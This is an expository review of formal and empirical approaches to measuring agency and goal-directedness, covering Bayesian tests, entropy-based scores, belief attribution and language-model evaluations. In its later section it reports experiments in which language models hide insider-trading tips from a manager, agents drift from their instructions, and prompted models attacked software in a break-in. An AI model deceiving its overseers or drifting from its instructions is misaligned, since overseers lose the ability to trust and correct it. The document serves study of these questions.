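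### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a device, some rule maps what it has observed to what it does next. If it is an agent, it pursues some goal, with occasional mistakes. Each hypothesis covers many possibilities, so the probability it gives to a behaviour is a weighted average over all the rules or all the goals. The hypotheses start out equally probable, and Bayes' rule then gives

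P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Physics predicts a falling stone's path better than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A goal is more useful for predicting the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead, but describing its rule takes a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" is about as simple as "keep the room at this temperature".

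Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move from its previous move and whatever is directly in front of it. There are 24 such combinations, which allow about 280 trillion deterministic rules. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and makes the best move except when it errs, which it does at an unknown rate. The table gives the surprise (minus the natural logarithm of the probability) of each path under each hypothesis. Lower surprise means the hypothesis fits the path better.

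| Path | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as probable if the triangle is an agent as if it isn't. For the wasteful path to the blue balloon, the ratio is nearly 100,000, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple rule would be unlikely to get there. The wasteful path is therefore stronger evidence of agency. The test measures how confident an observer should be that something is an agent, which is different from how much of an agent it is.

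A system can change goals and still count as an agent. In one trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back for the green one. Treating it as an agent with a single fixed goal gave a surprise of 92.1, worse than the 64.5 from treating it as a device. Allowing for an occasional change of goal reduced the surprise to 30.3.

Kenton and colleagues make two objections. The first is that the test can't work when a system has very few possible behaviours, because a simple rule is already as short as a description can be. The mouse on the ice, which chooses left or right without seeing anything first, is an example. Suppose the mouse is either a device that goes right at a fixed rate or an agent that wants to be on one side and makes mistakes at a fixed rate. If every rate is equally likely at the start, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so the probability that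 the mouse is an agent stays at 50% however long anyone watches.

Their second objection is that the test considers only what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent because its behaviour happens to be optimal. Their example, the rock in the pipe, seems slightly unfair, since "it stays put" predicts the rock's behaviour as well as any goal does. But the objection would apply to a wind-up toy whose fixed sequence of turns happened to lead straight to the magenta balloon. Moving the balloon would reveal the accident, but the test doesn't require this.

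The result also depends on the observer's starting assumptions. One standard choice is to write each rule as a computer program and give it a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. But a program can include instructions for working out the best way to pursue a goal, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a fixed number of bits. The evidence for agency could then never exceed that number of bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute. Since their framework does not penalise agents for planning, almost everything might then look like an agent, and they propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate. They accept that the result is subjective. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) proposes a different starting point, in which a program trained on an unrelated task uses its own behaviour as a guide to what agents do.

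### Predicting better than chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. Knowing a goal isn't enough to predict what a system will do, because one also needs to know how well it pursues the goal. They therefore consider a whole family of policies of varying competence. For each level of expected utility that is achievable, the family includes the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving it. When there is a single decision, these policies have the form

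P(action) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action)

The number β represents competence. When β is zero, the policy is completely random. As β grows, the policy chooses the best action more reliably. Negative values describe policies that tend to choose the worst action.

The score of a policy π uses whichever member of the family predicts it best:

MEG(π) = max over the family of E[sum over decisions of (log p − log(1/n))]

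Here p is the probability that the predicting policy assigns to the action taken, and n is the number of available actions. The average is over the situations and actions that occur when the system follows π. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best predictor also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which corresponds to β = ln 2. The mouse's score is

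0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that went there 90% of the time would score 0.37. Without the less competent policies in the family, the measure couldn't handle a mouse that sometimes makes mistakes. A model of a perfect mouse gives any mistake zero probability, so a single wrong turn would refute it.

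Unlike the adaptation definition, this measure applies to systems that have stopped learning. On the 70% of days that are dry, Mr Jones's goal of green grass predicts that he will run the sprinkler. On rainy days it doesn't predict what he will do, because the grass turns green anyway. His score is therefore 0.7 × 0.69, or 0.49 nats. The rain sensor wired to the valve behaves the same way, so it also scores 0.49.

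This treats the sensor much as Dennett would treat a thermostat, but it also shows how little the measure requires. The measure compares a goal only with random choice, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with simple rules. The rock scores zero if staying put is its only option. But suppose a modeller treats the rock's size as its decision, with halving the flow as its goal, and lists ten possible sizes, of which only one halves the flow. The rock then gets the maximum score of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, although it has never chosen anything. The objection about accidental success therefore applies here too.

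### Influence, failure and means to an end

Utility functions have no natural unit, so a measure of goal-directedness shouldn't depend on whether cheese is worth 1 or 2. A simpler method would fix β at 1 and measure how well the resulting policy predicts the mouse. If cheese were worth twice as much, that policy would go to the cheese more reliably, and a perfect mouse would seem more goal-directed. In the family used by MacDermott and colleagues, doubling the utility only halves the β of the best predictor, so the policy and the score stay the same.

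Under this measure, a system provably scores zero for any goal it can't influence. If no action affects the utility, every policy achieves the same utility, and the most random of these policies is to choose actions at random. The goal then predicts the system's actions no better than chance. This result is sensible for a rooster that crows before sunrise, since crowing doesn't make the sun rise. It is harder to accept for a football fan who wears a lucky shirt to every match. Because the measure uses the real effects of actions rather than the effects the agent believes in, the fan scores zero for wanting the team to win, even though this goal explains why the fan wears the shirt.

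A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always gets it, because the family includes negative values of β, which predict reliable failure just as well as positive values predict success. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident. A mouse would be very unlikely to miss the cheese a hundred times in a row by chance. They mention that one could instead give a minus sign to systems that do worse than chance.

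*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, measures agency as the highest probability with which any policy could achieve a goal minus the lowest. For the mouse on the ice, which can get the cheese between 30% and 70% of the time depending on its policy, this is 0.4. A separate "intention quotient" measures where the actual policy falls in that range, from 0 if it avoids the goal as well as possible to 1 if it achieves the goal as well as possible.

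Maximum entropy goal-directedness can't separate ends from means, unlike the distinctions that Kenton and colleagues draw between variables. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a target only through some intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. (This assumes that the observer considers every possible utility function over each set of variables.) This is useful in practice because an agent with plans for next week must also appear goal-directed about tomorrow, so an observer doesn't have to wait a week for the evidence.

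### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner. The rest of the top row is a cliff. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than its chosen move would. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. They scored each policy with respect to this known reward, and with respect to the utility function over the squares that best predicted the policy. They used a small neural network to search for that utility function.

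The first experiment varied how often the agent acted at random. When the share of random actions rose from 10% to 50%, the agent's score for the known reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2 nats, and its score for an unknown goal fell from 26.1 to 2.9 nats. Both scores were close to zero at 70%.

The direction of these results is reassuring, but the first drop is surprisingly large. A perfect policy scored 37.8 for the same reward, so making a tenth of its actions random removed almost the whole score. This is probably because the measure treats mistakes that lose a lot of reward as less likely than mistakes that lose little. An agent that errs at random sometimes walks straight towards the cliff, which a fairly competent policy in the family would almost never do. Orseau and colleagues assume instead that all mistakes are equally likely, so their method would probably rate this agent as more goal-directed.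 How goal-directed an imperfect system appears therefore depends on what sort of mistakes one expects from it.

In the second experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by adding more goal squares.

| Number of goal squares | Score for the known reward | Score for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
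| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate effort, so the score for the known reward mostly falls. It rises slightly at the end, which this explanation doesn't account for. The score for an unknown goal hardly changes, because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares and so looks strongly directed towards those squares in particular.

The top row also shows that the search can get stuck before it finds the best utility function. That function should predict at least as well as the true reward, but the one the search found scored 34.3, against 37.8 for the true reward. The search's results are therefore only lower bounds.

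### Goals that fit any behaviour

Searching for an unknown goal has a more basic problem, which is that every behaviour fits some goal. As Jørgensen and colleagues noted, every behaviour is optimal if all outcomes are equally valuable. One can also invent a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. A rock, a hurricane and a tossed coin each maximise some function of this kind, so if fitting some goal were enough, everything would be an agent.

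Methods based on prediction easily handle the constant goal, because it is compatible with every behaviour and so doesn't help predict any of them. An agent that didn't care where it went would find all four moves on the grid equally good, so the goal would give each one a probability of 1/4. The surprise for the triangle's 25 steps in circles would be at least 25 × ln 4, or 34.7, compared with 18.0 for a device. In maximum entropy goal-directedness, a constant utility predicts random choice and scores zero.

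The invented goal is harder to exclude because it predicts perfectly. Orseau and colleagues can exclude it by considering only a short list of goals, such as their four balloons, or by giving complicated goals a low prior probability. A goal that lists every move of a long path needs a long description, so its low prior probability cancels the gain from predicting the path.

MacDermott and colleagues measure goals only over variables other than the system's own actions, such as the agent's position on the grid. If utility could depend directly on actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. For the same reason, they warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. One would need to look at something the text affects. But the score may be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable that the system's goal is about.

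Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start with randomly chosen goals. They compare how likely a policy is to arise in two ways:

goal-directedness = P(policy | someone chose a random reward and optimised for it) / P(policy | someone chose the policy at random)

Rewards made to fit one particular behaviour are a tiny fraction of all possible rewards, so they have little effect on the result. Another version uses only sparse rewards in the numerator, which are close to zero in most situations, because an agent has to plan further ahead to obtain them.

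These probabilities are hard to calculate, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a policy came from optimising a reward. If the estimate is 90%, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. They generated 10,000 small worlds with ten states and four actions, used an optimal policy in half of them and a random policy in the rest, and tested various features of the policies as inputs to the classifier. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed where it was. The classifier rated policies that moved on and could reach more states as more goal-directed. This pattern may hold for most random rewards, but a guard whose job was to stay at the door would get a low score.

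### When the situation changes

The robot mouse learned to go to a lamp because the cheese was always under it. If the lamp can be on either side of the training room, the robot scores 0.69 nats for pursuing the cheese and the same for pursuing the lamp. If someone then puts the cheese on a random side, the robot's score for the cheese falls to zero, while its score for the lamp stays at 0.69. If the cheese is always on the side away from the lamp, the score for the cheese returns to 0.69, because reliably missing the cheese counts as much as reliably reaching it.

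The robot's policy is the same in all three rooms, but the score depends on the situations that the system meets. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two policies that differ only in their first step may lead the system to different parts of the world for the rest of its time, and so receive very different scores.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest borrowing the idea of interventions from Kenton and colleagues, but leave this to future work. An experimenter would change the environment and measure the score after each change. A true goal should keep predicting the system's behaviour, as the lamp does here, while a spurious goal should stop. Interventions would also help with the rock, which would no longer halve the flow if the pipe were wider. But the result depends on which changes the experimenter chooses. The robot would still pass as a cheese-seeker if no test separated the cheese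 from the lamp.

Observing a system in its usual environment, however long, cannot always replace the interventions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this even under assumptions that favour the observer: the system always does what is best according to its world model, this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the usual environment, and the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise.

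Bellot and colleagues give an example in which an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Doctors want to use the system for new patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that make the same predictions about ordinary patients. In the first model, treatment A works for 20% of the new patients and treatment B for 80%. In the second, A works for 80% and B for 40%. Someone who had watched the system treat any number of ordinary patients couldn't tell which model it had, so they couldn't predict which treatment it would choose for the new patients.

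The observer can still learn something from the data on ordinary patients. Bellot and colleagues calculate from these data that the system could believe B to be as much as 40 percentage points worse than A, but no more. They also prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. Roughly, this is easier when the new situation was common in the old data. If most ordinary patients had had this blood pressure, two models could not differ as much.

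### Measurements on language models

A low score on any of these measures can mean either that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it isn't good at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the capabilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance)

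A model scores 1 if it performs as well as it can, however weak or strong it is, and less if it performs below its ability. Performing worse than chance gives a negative score.

To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues divide a task into parts and test each part separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has an error of about 10%. The researchers first measure the model's errors when it only has to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If the simulated builder averaged 17 cm and the model 16.5 cm, the model would score (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

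Other tasks involved building two towers of nearly equal height, in some cases with random changes to the model's actions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one.

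The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues looked at how persistently each one rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests they had found a fairly stable property of the models. It was also different from skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower to instructions, but no better than the others when they also had to plan it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, though not to the level its capabilities would have allowed.

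The measure covers only the goal stated in the instructions. Developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish quickly, so a model that takes only one measurement may be pursuing a different goal effectively. The method also assumes that models try harder at small tasks than at large ones. If a model made equally little effort at both, the method would underestimate its capabilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the scores are out of date.

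Newer studies test whether models stick to a goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) followed agents through more than 100,000 tokens, the units of text that language models process, while giving them competing goals. All the agents drifted further from their instructions in settings that pressured them to drift.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how consistent a model's mistakes are. They ask it the same question at least 30 times and divide its error into bias, which comes from its average answer, and variance, which comes from differences between its answers. The share due to variance is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction. This share rose as the models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, reasoned for longer. Question difficulty doesn't fully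 explain this rise, because it also appeared when they compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AI systems may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Inconsistent mistakes are evidence that a system isn't pursuing such a goal. Consistent mistakes are weaker evidence that it is, because a model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has probably just learned the wrong fact.

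Xu and Rivera also applied their classifier to a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They trained copies of it on maths problems, grading some on every token of an answer and others on only one or ten random tokens, as a stand-in for dense and sparse rewards. The classifier could distinguish the copies by their internal activity, even on a second set of problems. But grading fewer tokens doesn't obviously give a model more distant goals, so the classifier may have detected only a difference in training. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this step and argues more generally that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

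In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal one step at a time. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to familiar layouts. But when a maze had a key and no door to unlock, the model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

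They also tested whether the model's other wrong moves were reasonable given how it represented the maze. They trained a second network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, which produced a blurred map with the agent and the goal in roughly the right places. On average, 58% of the wrong moves would have been optimal if this map had been correct. Some of these matches could be chance, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. The model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed one. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity to move the agent or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they have yet to show that the model uses the map they recovered to choose its moves.

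## Must an agent's beliefs and goals exist inside it?

We would ordinarily say that Mr Jones runs his sprinkler because he wants green grass and believes that water will produce it. This explanation refers to something inside Mr Jones, whereas Kenton et al. and MacDermott et al. consider only what he does or would do. Some philosophers and researchers hold that a system acts for reasons only if it has the right sort of internal states and these produce its behaviour in the right way, but it is hard to say what the right way is.

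### Reasons as causes

*Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) reprints a 1963 essay that defends a causal theory of action. On this theory, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that a particular action is of that kind. Having a reason for an action isn't enough to explain it. For example, a man may want green grass and know that the sprinkler would help, but turn it on only to chase a cat off the lawn. Davidson argues that a reason explains an action only if it causes the action. Many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons couldn't be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus.

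A reason also explains an action only under some descriptions. In one of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly warns a prowler that someone is home. He has performed one action, which we can describe in several ways. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he warned the prowler.

*Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks 2004) notes that Davidson's theory gives only a necessary condition for acting intentionally. A belief and a want can cause the thing they would justify without the person doing it intentionally. Davidson discusses a man who shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. He also describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of a companion on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so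 unnerves him that his grip loosens. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains.

One could deal with the pig example by requiring the result to come about roughly as the person planned. This doesn't help with the climber, because the causal chain goes wrong before his hand moves. Speaks mentions another reply, which requires people to guide their simple movements while making them. Someone who lets go on purpose can stop halfway, but the nervous climber isn't guiding his fingers at all. But the climber's beliefs and wants would then have to cause the guidance in the right way too. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way, though he still thought that reasons are causes.

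The climber is also a test case for the adaptation definition. Suppose he knew that the rope was tied to his harness, so that loosening his grip wouldn't free him. The thought would not unnerve him, and he would hold on. His behaviour therefore depends on the effect of his action, much as an agent's does. But suppose he were holding a device that released the rope when he squeezed it. A climber who had decided to drop his companion would squeeze, while the nervous one would still loosen his grip. Jørgensen and colleagues require a rational response to every change, so they would not count the nervous climber as an agent, but an experimenter who tested only the harness case would wrongly conclude that he was one.

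### A test for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* offers a formal test of what an agent intends. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become at least as good once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the insurance pays $100,000, the garage is worth $40,000 to Bob, and he would pay $1,000 to spare Alice's car. Burning the garage is then worth 100 − 40 − 1 = 59 thousand dollars to him. The test changes what would happen if he left the garage alone:

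| Situation | Bob burns the garage | Bob leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 59 | 0 |
| The insurance pays either way | 59 | 100 |
| The car is destroyed either way | 59 | −1 |

If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to collect the insurance. He would still start it if the car were doomed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. In general, if π is the agent's policy and π′ an alternative, the test looks for a set of outcomes Y such that

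E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with Y fixed at the values it would have under π]

The set must contain nothing unnecessary. Fixing both the insurance and the car would make leaving the garage alone worth 99, but fixing only the insurance is enough.

The test uses sets because people may act for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives to charity at a cost of 5 units and gets three benefits worth 4 each: she helps people, impresses her friends and pays less tax. She also gets a newsletter that she doesn't care about. Giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she were guaranteed one benefit regardless, keeping her money would be worth only 4, but if she were guaranteed any two, it would be worth 8, more than giving. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. She doesn't intend the newsletter, because it belongs to no such pair.

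A result can count as unintended under this test even though the agent wanted it. If Bob disliked Alice and would have paid $5,000 to see her car burn, the insurance alone would still be enough to explain the fire, so the destruction of the car would count as unintended. This is reasonable if the question is why he lit the fire, but Alice might still say that he intended to destroy her car.

What an agent intends depends on its own causal model of the world, which may be wrong. In the paper's example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so hitting the pedestrian has no effect on his uncle, and Louis doesn't intend to kill his uncle by hitting the pedestrian. But the formal test doesn't solve the problem of the climber. If a modeller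 draws the loosening of the climber's grip as a decision, the test classifies being rid of the weight as intended, because he would have no reason to let go if the weight were going to disappear anyway. To avoid this mistake, the modeller must already know that the climber didn't decide to let go.

Since it is hard to find out what causal model an AI system has, the paper also gives a behavioural version of the test. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system changes its policy. The two versions provably agree if the system chooses the best policy after every intervention, and chooses its original policy over an alternative only when the original is strictly better.

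In one trial, GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin, which is evidence that it had intended the user to get medical help. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make C-4. The paper suggests that the mention of C-4 may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Only the second explanation is compatible with an intention to teach the user, and these responses can't show which is right.

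### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a machine's internal states and ask whether someone could consistently interpret them as beliefs. Each input moves the machine to a new state, possibly at random, and its current state determines its output. Biehl and Virgo look for a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) that the machine could be solving. The POMDP describes an imagined world with a hidden state that the machine's actions may change, sensor readings that give partial information about that state, and rewards that depend on the state and the action.

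The machine has to meet two conditions:

1. Each internal state corresponds to a probability distribution over the hidden states, and whenever an input arrives, the machine moves to a state whose distribution is the one that Bayes' rule requires.
2. In every internal state, the output is the best action in the POMDP for something with those beliefs.

Biehl and Virgo call the machine together with the POMDP an agent.

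A robot mouse with a simple counter meets both conditions. The counter starts at zero, goes up by one when the robot smells cheese on the right, and goes down by one when it smells cheese on the left. The robot heads right if the counter is above zero and left otherwise. Imagine a world in which the cheese always stays on one side, each smell comes from the correct side 75% of the time, and the robot earns a point whenever it heads for the cheese. By Bayes' rule, each smell from the right multiplies the odds that the cheese is on the right by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. If both sides are equally likely at first, a counter at n corresponds to odds of 3ⁿ to 1:

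| Counter | Probability that the cheese is on the right | The same, if smells are 90% reliable | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 10% | Left |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | Left |
| 1 | 75% | 90% | Right |
| 2 | 90% | 99% | Right |

The third column shows that the same machine also fits a world with more reliable smells. Nothing in the counter determines which set of beliefs is the real one.

This reading doesn't depend on the robot's actual surroundings. There may be no cheese, or the smells may come from a leaking pipe. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily correct. The rewards are also part of the interpretation, and the machine never observes them. This approach accounts for mistaken agents better than maximum entropy goal-directedness does. The football fan with the lucky shirt scores zero on that measure, but one can consistently interpret the fan as wanting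 the team to win and believing the shirt helps.

The machine's history doesn't matter either. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, Biehl and Virgo would examine only the finished thermostat. Their verdict would stay the same if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. One could say the thermostat still acts on the belief that the heater warms the room.

Their definition is too strict in requiring exact Bayesian updating and optimal action, which few animals or trained programs are likely to achieve. It is also far too broad, because any machine whose inputs fully determine how its states change, such as a vending machine, solves some POMDP. To construct one, let the world's hidden state always be a copy of the machine's own state, and let the reward be 1 for whatever output the machine gives in that state and 0 for any other. The machine then has perfectly accurate beliefs about this world and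 always acts optimally in it. The definition would need a further rule to exclude problems invented to fit a machine, as with goals invented to fit a system's behaviour.

### Agents that set or change their own rules

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object that Biehl and Virgo, like Kenton and colleagues, describe agents from the outside. They want a mechanism inside the agent that starts its actions. They also think that the beliefs and wants in Davidson's account of action can't provide this mechanism if they merely depend on brain activity, because the brain activity alone would then cause the agent's actions.

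Ohmura and colleagues' model has two levels. The lower level contains physical quantities, such as connection strengths in neural networks. Each network computes a function, X or Y, which can't change unless those quantities change. The upper level contains a list of symbols that specifies an equation for the functions to satisfy, such as XY = YX. The lower level adjusts the connections to reduce the difference between the two sides, as a thermostat does with the actual and desired temperatures. A separate law, P, changes the list from time to time, giving the system a new target. They identify this law with the "I" that initiates actions.

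The upper level is independent only because the model places the list outside the lower level. A real machine has to store the list somewhere. If we count that memory as part of the lower level, the lower level determines everything that happens, and by Ohmura and colleagues' reasoning the upper level has no causal power. A heating system whose timer switches it between keeping two rooms equally warm and keeping one warmer also seems to have much the same structure as the model. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't yet clear how a system could determine meaningful goals for itself.

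Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, have a more modest aim. They sort systems into three classes. The first responds only to the current input. The second has a memory but a fixed rule for combining past and present inputs. In the third, the system's own activity changes the rule:

R(t) = T(t) applied to the input at time t, plus noise

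T(t + 1) = G(T(t), R(t))

Here R is the response, T is the current rule and G determines how the rule changes. Kagan and colleagues think that belonging to the third class is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

Simulations compared a thermostat, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received) and a memristor that gradually adjusts its own sensitivity. In plots of output against a regularly varying input, the thermostat showed no memory, the ordinary memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, and the self-adjusting memristor traced a loop that slowly drifted.

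Carey's objection about policies also applies to their distinction between a memory and a changing rule. We can treat T(t) as part of the system's memory, and then the system follows one fixed rule, given by the two equations above. The evidence from the drifting loop also consists of inputs and outputs, although Kagan and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough to identify agents.

### Whose goal is it?

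A goal that guides a system's behaviour may still belong to someone else. Shkolnikov (2026) makes this point in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* about experiments in which language models deceive people. Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and compares this with Davidson's requirement that a reason cause the action it explains.

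Shkolnikov tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one experiment, the models had to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. The text before that question was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time, and the different answers couldn't have reflected different earlier choices. When the instructions specified the secret option, the models gave it about 99.9% probability. A model's report of what it chose, or why, is therefore weak evidence that the choice or reason existed beforehand.

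Other experiments adapted a 2023 study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which a language model plays a trader who profits from an insider tip. A manager asks whether the trader had inside information. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The possibility of misleading someone therefore affected the models' answers, as one would expect of real deception. But the effect depended heavily on wording, falling from 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen on positively phrased questions to 8 and 1 on negatively phrased ones.

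Shkolnikov then asked where the strategy came from. Some instructions gave the trader only a goal that concealment would serve, while others also told it to hide the source of its information. Adding the instruction to hide the source raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Even without that instruction, the models might have learned the strategy from their training data. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment on deception shows that the goal is the model's own. The same argument applies to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The prompt gave the models the task of attacking software, and the surrounding program repeatedly prompted them to continue. This explains the overall task, but not where the models' intermediate aims came from.

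The argument is convincing about prompts but weaker about training. People get many of their goals from evolution and upbringing, but we usually still consider those goals their own. Similarly, training gave the robot mouse the goal of reaching the lamp, which was never its developers' goal. It seems better to ask what would have to change for the goal to disappear. If removing a sentence from the prompt is enough, the goal depends on whoever wrote the prompt, but wherever the goal came from, it is in the system if the system pursues it under many different prompts and surrounding programs.

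### A lookup table that copies an agent

Suppose an engineer records in a table what the robot with the counter would do after every possible sequence of smells. A second robot keeps track of its place in the table and carries out the action listed there. The two robots behave identically, so they get the same score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness and the same probability of being an agent under Orseau and colleagues' method. They also respond in the same way to every change an experimenter could make to the cheese or the smells.

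Biehl and Virgo's definition does not distinguish the two robots, even though it concerns internal states. The second robot's place in the table corresponds to a sequence of smells, and therefore to a probability that the cheese is on the right. These probabilities follow Bayes' rule and the stored actions are optimal, so the definition counts the second robot as an agent with the same beliefs as the first.

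Davidson's theory gives a reason to treat the two robots differently. A table entry such as "go right" is neither a belief about the cheese nor a desire for it. If a thinking mouse had supplied the entries, its beliefs and desires would have indirectly caused the second robot's movements, but they would be the mouse's reasons, not the robot's. Kagan and colleagues would presumably reject the table too, because nothing in it changes. But a table that copied their adjustable memristor would produce the same drifting loop, so their measurements couldn't distinguish the table from the memristor.

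Interventions inside the two robots can distinguish them. If someone changes the first robot's counter from 2 to −2, the robot behaves from then on as if it had smelled cheese on the left. Moving the second robot to another place in its table has the same effect, which supports the idea that its place acts as a belief. To make the first robot avoid cheese, someone has to reverse the one rule that turns its counter into a direction. The second robot has no such rule, so someone would have to rewrite every entry in its table to change its goal. For up to 100 smells, the counter needs 201 states and the table needs about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries.

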